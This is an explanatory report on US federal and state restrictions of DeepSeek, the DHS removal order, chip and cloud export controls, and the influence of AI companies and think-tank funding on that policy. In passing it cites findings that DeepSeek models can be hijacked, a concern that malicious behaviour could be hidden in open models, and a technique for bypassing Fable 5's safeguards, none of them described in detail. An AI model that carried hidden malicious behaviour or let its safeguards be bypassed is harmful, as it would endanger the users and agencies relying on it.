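The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act is the narrower bill. Its Senate version, S. 765, would prohibit executive agencies from using DeepSeek. It covers "the DeepSeek application" and any successor that High-Flyer or a company it owns develops or provides. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write standards for removing the application. The wording closely follows the 2022 law that took TikTok off federal devices, which makes exceptions for law enforcement, national security work and security research. The term "application" clearly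 includes the chatbot, but it is less clear whether it includes weights an agency runs on its own servers. An American company's product built on those weights seems to fall outside the bill.

Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would ban all foreign adversaries' AI models, not just DeepSeek's, from federal IT systems, much as his committee had recommended in April 2025. As introduced that June, it would create a public list of such models and allow narrow exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. The bill had still not passed on 19 October 2026, when Moolenaar described what it would do "if passed" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

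Congress passed a law in December 2025 targeting DeepSeek's use in intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

### State and agency bans

States moved faster than Congress. In early 2025, the executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek without waiting for their legislatures, as Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes.

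Virginia's executive order forbids state employees to download or use "DeepSeek's AI" on state-issued devices, and contractors to do so on equipment the state owns or leases. The wording is broad enough to cover a copy of the weights on a state laptop as well as the app. The order also forbids anyone to download or use DeepSeek's AI through a state-run wireless network. A visitor to a state office would therefore break the rule by opening the app on a private phone over the office wifi, but not over a mobile connection.

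Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills to keep DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models off state devices, and both bills were still pending in mid-February 2025. Gottheimer and LaHood wrote to 47 governors that March, presumably leaving out the three whose states had already acted.

At first, federal agencies decided for themselves whether to block DeepSeek. The Commerce Department confirmed in 2025 that it had used this discretion, according to Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026). South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries had similar worries about data and blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025.

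### The Homeland Security order

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) replaced these separate decisions with one rule for civilian agencies, Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01. It published the order in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 20 October 2026, months after issuing it. Bot Mutiny gives the order's date as 24 July, while Johnson reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, ordered the exclusion in a letter dated 26 June.

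The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It created a council of officials from the White House budget office, DHS, the Pentagon, the Justice and Commerce departments and two other bodies, according to an official notice on GovInfo. The council reviews suppliers that might endanger national security, and it can take referrals from outside the government. DHS then decides whether to act on the council's recommendations for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies, and the director of national intelligence for intelligence agencies. A company has only limited recourse once an order is issued, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

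Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products at once and remove any they have. The order exempts national security systems and systems for compartmented intelligence. Other agencies can ask for an exception if they have a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function. Bot Mutiny quotes the deadline for asking as "within 60 days of the issuance of this Order". If the 60 days began on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. Johnson instead says agencies must apply 60 days in advance, which doesn't fit the quoted wording.

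Most of DHS's reasons concern the app, chiefly the risk that employees' prompts would reach the Chinese authorities. The order also cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app. DHS wrote only that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". CAISI's findings on hijacking are a better reason for keeping the weights out of government systems. DHS was also more careful than OpenAI about who runs DeepSeek, calling the company "privately-owned" where OpenAI had written "state-controlled".

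Distillation does not seem to have been a reason for the DHS order. In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" (small pieces of text) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The order is dated before the advisory and does not cite it.

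The hardest part of the order to apply is its ban on "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase it does not define. The ban surely covers an American chatbot that runs on DeepSeek's weights. It could also cover a small model trained on R1's answers, or an ordinary program whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code. Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, read the ban broadly, as covering any technology built with the aid of DeepSeek's models. On that reading, agencies would need to know whether their suppliers' programmers use DeepSeek. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, expected these products to be hard to track.

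The order also covers contractors and subcontractors, as Woollacott notes. Under standard federal contract terms, they may not supply a banned product or use one to carry out the contract, but they may use one in work for other customers. The order doesn't stop other businesses or private individuals from using DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) points out.

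Moolenaar welcomed the order, while China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". Johnson notes that the privacy concerns could also apply to American models. He also notes that the order names no Chinese developer except DeepSeek, although officials have similar worries about others such as Moonshot and Alibaba.

### Chips and cloud computing

The H20 licence requirement was the Trump administration's first new limit on chip exports, according to Mintz. The administration later relented on both the H20 and the H200.

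The government has also held back from punishing DeepSeek directly. The Select Committee wanted BIS to consider the company for the Entity List. A listing would require American firms to get a licence before exporting to DeepSeek, but it would not stop Americans from using its models. In June 2026, *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a news report reposted on a blog, reported that officials had held off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms they considered security risks.

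Renting chips has become a bigger concern than buying them. In June 2026 Moolenaar and Gottheimer backed a bill to make renting harder for Chinese AI labs. It would require American cloud companies to find out whether certain foreign customers are using US data centres to train AI models, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). The bill had no title or number at that point. Another Moolenaar bill from the same period, the GUARD Act, concerns imported robots, not chips.

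The Commerce Department went further on 16 November 2026 with a rule that blocks Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely. Moolenaar praised it in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale" to China. That is true of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but not of the H200. The rule also makes the June bill more useful, because a cloud company can turn away Chinese AI labs only if it knows who its customers are.

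## Did lawmakers and think tanks take their case from the AI companies?

Lawmakers and think tanks mostly did not take their case from the AI companies, although the companies supplied much of the evidence on distillation. Several think tanks made the same arguments for chip controls as Anthropic, and CSIS quoted Anthropic's chief executive, but the controls were already more than two years old when R1 came out. Members of Congress were calling for limits on Chinese models six weeks before OpenAI's submission to the White House.

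### What CSIS said about chip controls

Gregory Allen, who wrote CSIS's March 2025 study of DeepSeek, ran the think tank's AI centre and had earlier worked on AI strategy at the Pentagon. He argued that DeepSeek's success owed a lot to a flaw in the October 2022 rules, which let Nvidia keep selling chips with slower data links to China. Nvidia made one of these chips, the A800, by blowing tiny fuses in finished A100s to slow their data links; another, the H800, also took some redesign. These chips were good enough that Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle better ones until the government fixed the flaw a year later.

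Other technical work supports this account. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) calculated that DeepSeek's methods could have achieved its reported efficiency on H800s. It found no technical evidence that the company had evaded the controls, but warned that it is hard to infer from a model which chips trained it.

Allen did not conclude that the controls had failed. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. After R1's release, DeepSeek had to stop accepting new users for a while. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a chip shortage was a far more likely cause.

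Allen wrote that the controls could "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts, and that an American lead of more than a year or two was unrealistic. Smuggling was one reason. Journalists at The Information had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million, while BIS had fewer than 600 employees to police every kind of controlled export.

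Huawei was the other reason. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than 2 million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, and about a quarter of the chips fail during assembly, so the dies would yield roughly 750,000 working chips. Each could run models at about 60% of an H100's performance, although DeepSeek reportedly found them unattractive for training. Much of this comes from unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

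In *DeepSeek*, his April 2025 testimony to a House science subcommittee, Allen said that a Chinese chip industry able to supply DeepSeek and its competitors was a greater threat to America's lead in AI than DeepSeek itself. He wanted more money and skilled staff for BIS. Neither the study nor the testimony proposes a ban on Chinese models.

### Did the controls make DeepSeek more efficient?

Angela Zhang, a law professor whom Allen quotes, wrote that by limiting China's access to chips, the United States had "inadvertently spurred its innovation". Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) similarly argued that American engineers with plenty of chips feel less pressure to use them well, and that China will have both efficient methods and advanced chips once it learns to make the chips itself. It recommended domestic investment and light regulation, and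 warned that broad controls cost American companies sales.

Allen accepted that the H800's limits had steered DeepSeek towards particular techniques, but he had three replies to Zhang:

- AI companies everywhere were already trying to become more efficient, because it saves them a great deal of money. High-Flyer had been preoccupied with fast computing before the controls existed.
- Zhang's argument does not consider how much further China might have got with more chips. Allen thought it "entirely possible" that China would already be ahead.
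- Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so every chip sold to China would have come at the expense of a customer elsewhere, usually an American one.

The second reply is the most important but also the hardest to test, since nobody can observe a China without controls. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim offer a more practical check in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They argue that if a shortage of computing power led to better innovation, small startups would be leading the field, and they are not. They add that a shortage limits how many experiments a company can run, so it can encourage efficiency and still slow progress overall.

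Zhang was probably right about some of DeepSeek's methods. According to CSET's *DeepSeek’s release of an open-weight frontier AI model*, two researchers at the Georgetown University research centre thought that limits on computing power had "likely catalysed" some of the company's innovations. Opinion within CSIS varied too. Its *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* says R1 arrived "contrary to what export controls promised", a harsher verdict than Allen's.

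By the end of the year Allen had put more weight on the controls' side effects. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that chip controls had both helped and hindered Chinese firms at different times. The Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC began replacing American technology in 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it, because it feared future ones. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on this full time. But China also came to dominate solar panels, where the United States had not controlled the manufacturing equipment. Allen argued that export controls alone do not explain why Chinese industries catch up.

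Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the Chinese labs' shortage of computing power partly to export controls and partly to limited capital. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned just over $53 billion across three years. Lifting the controls would therefore not have put Chinese labs level with American ones, at least not quickly.

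### Agreement, citation and praise

Two other think tanks took positions close to Amodei's within a week of his essay, which appeared on 29 January 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) came out the next day, and the RAND commentary on 5 February. Both think tanks wanted the government to restrict the H20 and strengthen BIS, and argued that efficient methods are worth more to whoever has the most chips. Neither piece cites Amodei, and both came out so soon after his essay that they more likely drew on an existing debate than on the essay itself.

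The Foundation for American Innovation also disagreed with OpenAI about openness, at least in emphasis. It worried that someone could hide malicious behaviour in an open model, but it wanted American companies to release better open models and the government to audit them. It expected hundreds or thousands of new open models and thought attempts to control their release through licensing would probably fail.

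CNAS was also optimistic about the controls. In July 2025, CNAS (2025) expected the gap between American and Chinese AI to widen if technical trends held and the controls increasingly hindered China, but so far the gap has narrowed. CNAS's agreement with Anthropic about chips does not imply that it endorsed the company, and there is no sign that its analysts publicly praised Amodei's essay or OpenAI's proposals.

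Allen did cite Anthropic's Amodei on why companies spend their savings on bigger models, how hard it is to prevent distillation, and the importance of chips. He came closest to praise when he wrote that Amodei had "succinctly posed" the key question, which was whether China could get millions of chips. But Allen answered it differently, using his own research. Amodei doubted that Chinese chips would compete any time soon, while Allen expected Huawei to have millions within a year or two, though with weaker performance and poor software.

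### Who funds the think tanks?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears on the donor lists of CSIS or CNAS. The CNAS list includes even small donors but covers the year to September 2024, before R1 was released. CSIS's *Corporations* list is undated and includes companies that gave $5,000 or more. Both think tanks say they take no institutional positions, so their analysts speak for themselves. Allen's March study had no direct sponsor.

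The companies' investors and suppliers do appear among the think tanks' donors. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft each gave CNAS at least $500,000, and Google gave at least $250,000. All three also gave CSIS at least $100,000. But Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China, funds both think tanks too. Brookings disclosed in its article criticising the controls that its donors included Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Corporate funding therefore explains little about which side a think tank took.

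Only $2.9 million of RAND's $469.7 million revenue in the 2025 financial year came from companies, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. But some of its philanthropic donors have links to Anthropic, including Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the company, and Coefficient Giving, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, also invested early. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving also gave CNAS at least $500,000. These donors have funded work on the dangers of AI for years, so profit is not the obvious explanation for their grants, but the connection is worth knowing when reading either institution's work on AI.

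Some think tanks take money directly from the companies in this dispute. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Our Supporters* lists both Anthropic and Nvidia among those giving the think tank more than $10,000.

### Lobbying and the charge of commercial motive

The case for a commercial motive is strongest with OpenAI. It gave the Select Committee evidence against DeepSeek, and in March 2025 it proposed a rule that could have kept DeepSeek's models out of American data centres. It was also open about wanting a larger market share. OpenAI had an obvious conflict of interest because it both accused a competitor and proposed the remedy, but that doesn't make its evidence false.

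Chip controls would help Anthropic by slowing its Chinese competitors and, if Allen is right about the shortage, leaving more Nvidia chips for American buyers. Anthropic's lobbying has also grown. Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that the company spent just over $5.1 million on lobbying between 2023 and 2025, including $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025, and mentions similar increases at OpenAI. These sums are not especially large for the industry. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.62 million in 2025 alone, according to Raw Story. The totals also cover issues unrelated to China, such as state AI laws.

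David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. But Sacks was mainly complaining about state regulation of AI, not chips or DeepSeek. Amodei responded with a post about Anthropic's cooperation with the administration.

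In spring 2025 Anthropic called for stricter chip controls and described smugglers hiding chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia told CNBC that these were "tall tales" and that American firms should concentrate on innovation. The networks that The Information found suggest that large-scale smuggling was real, although Anthropic's details do sound odd.

Nvidia had at least as much money at stake as Anthropic, and it got more of what it wanted. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reports that one of Nvidia's lobbying firms disclosed work on international trade in semiconductors. The administration approved sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China, and Congress dropped limits on such sales from the defence bill for 2026. These decisions were a significant defeat for AI labs if the labs were directing policy on China.

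Amodei's essay contains Anthropic's best reply to the charge. He had argued for stronger controls a few weeks earlier, before R1 made DeepSeek famous, and he thought many claims about the threat to American AI leadership were "greatly overstated". He therefore probably did not take up the cause to hurt DeepSeek. Anthropic still had a commercial interest, because limits on Chinese labs' chips would have helped it before R1 as well.

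### Who asked first?

The order of events also suggests that lawmakers did not simply adopt the companies' requests. The United States began restricting chipmaking equipment for China in 2019 and AI chips in 2022, before Anthropic began lobbying in 2023. In 2024, the House passed a bill on renting chips remotely, but it stalled in the Senate.

| Measure | Who acted or asked for it, and when |
|---|---|
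| Controls on leading AI chips | Biden administration, 2022 |
| Limits on renting chips remotely | House of Representatives, 2024; Foundation for American Innovation, 30 January 2025; Select Committee, April 2025 |
| Controls on the H20 | Amodei, 29 January 2025; Foundation for American Innovation, 30 January; RAND, 5 February; Select Committee, April |
| Ban on AI imports from China | Hawley, 29 January 2025 |
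| Ban on federal purchases of Chinese models | Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, 29 January 2025 |
| Limits on some models in American and allied data centres | OpenAI, 13 March 2025 |
| More resources for BIS | RAND, February 2025; CSIS, March; Select Committee, April; Clark for Anthropic, September |
| Treating distillation as industrial espionage | Select Committee, April 2026, after accusations by OpenAI and Anthropic |

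The companies had the most influence in the case shown in the last row. Outsiders could see that early DeepSeek models generated text identifying themselves as ChatGPT, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had the account records, and the committee relied heavily on what the two companies told it. The companies' influence on the H20 decision is harder to judge, because Amodei, think tanks and lawmakers all asked for the same thing at about the same time. Private meetings could have shaped any of these requests without leaving a public record.

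### When lawmakers went against the companies

Hawley's bill went well beyond anything OpenAI or Anthropic had publicly requested, and its effects on open-source code and joint research could have hurt American AI labs too.

Moolenaar has also opposed a deal that could have earned OpenAI money. In November 2026, after reports that Microsoft might sell ByteDance cloud services and access to OpenAI's models, he said Microsoft "should not sell AI tools to ByteDance". The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026) adds that the committee had asked Microsoft for a briefing. His position was in line with OpenAI's own 2025 proposal that countries like China should lose access to American models.

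The committee's report on Chinese open-weight models, published two days later, also conflicts in part with the companies' interests. It called for cheap American alternatives, which would help businesses stop using DeepSeek but would compete with the closed models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

In June 2026, the government used export controls against Anthropic itself. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company shut off both models for every customer to comply. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department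 had sent the directive.

Anthropic believed that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and said that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It still supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set in law. The episode shows that Anthropic did not control how the government used export controls. It is much weaker evidence about the company's motives in 2025, since a company can ask for a restriction without expecting to become its target.

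Sureka's *Washington export curbs on Anthropic models lift competitive pressure from Chinese AI* summarises a Financial Times argument that the order would help Chinese companies because customers abroad could no longer count on access to American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost about a sixtieth as much as Fable 5 for the same amount of output, and customers could run it on their own servers. In the first half of June, Chinese models held four of the top five places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Most of that period came before the order, so Chinese models were already popular when Anthropic's customers lost access.
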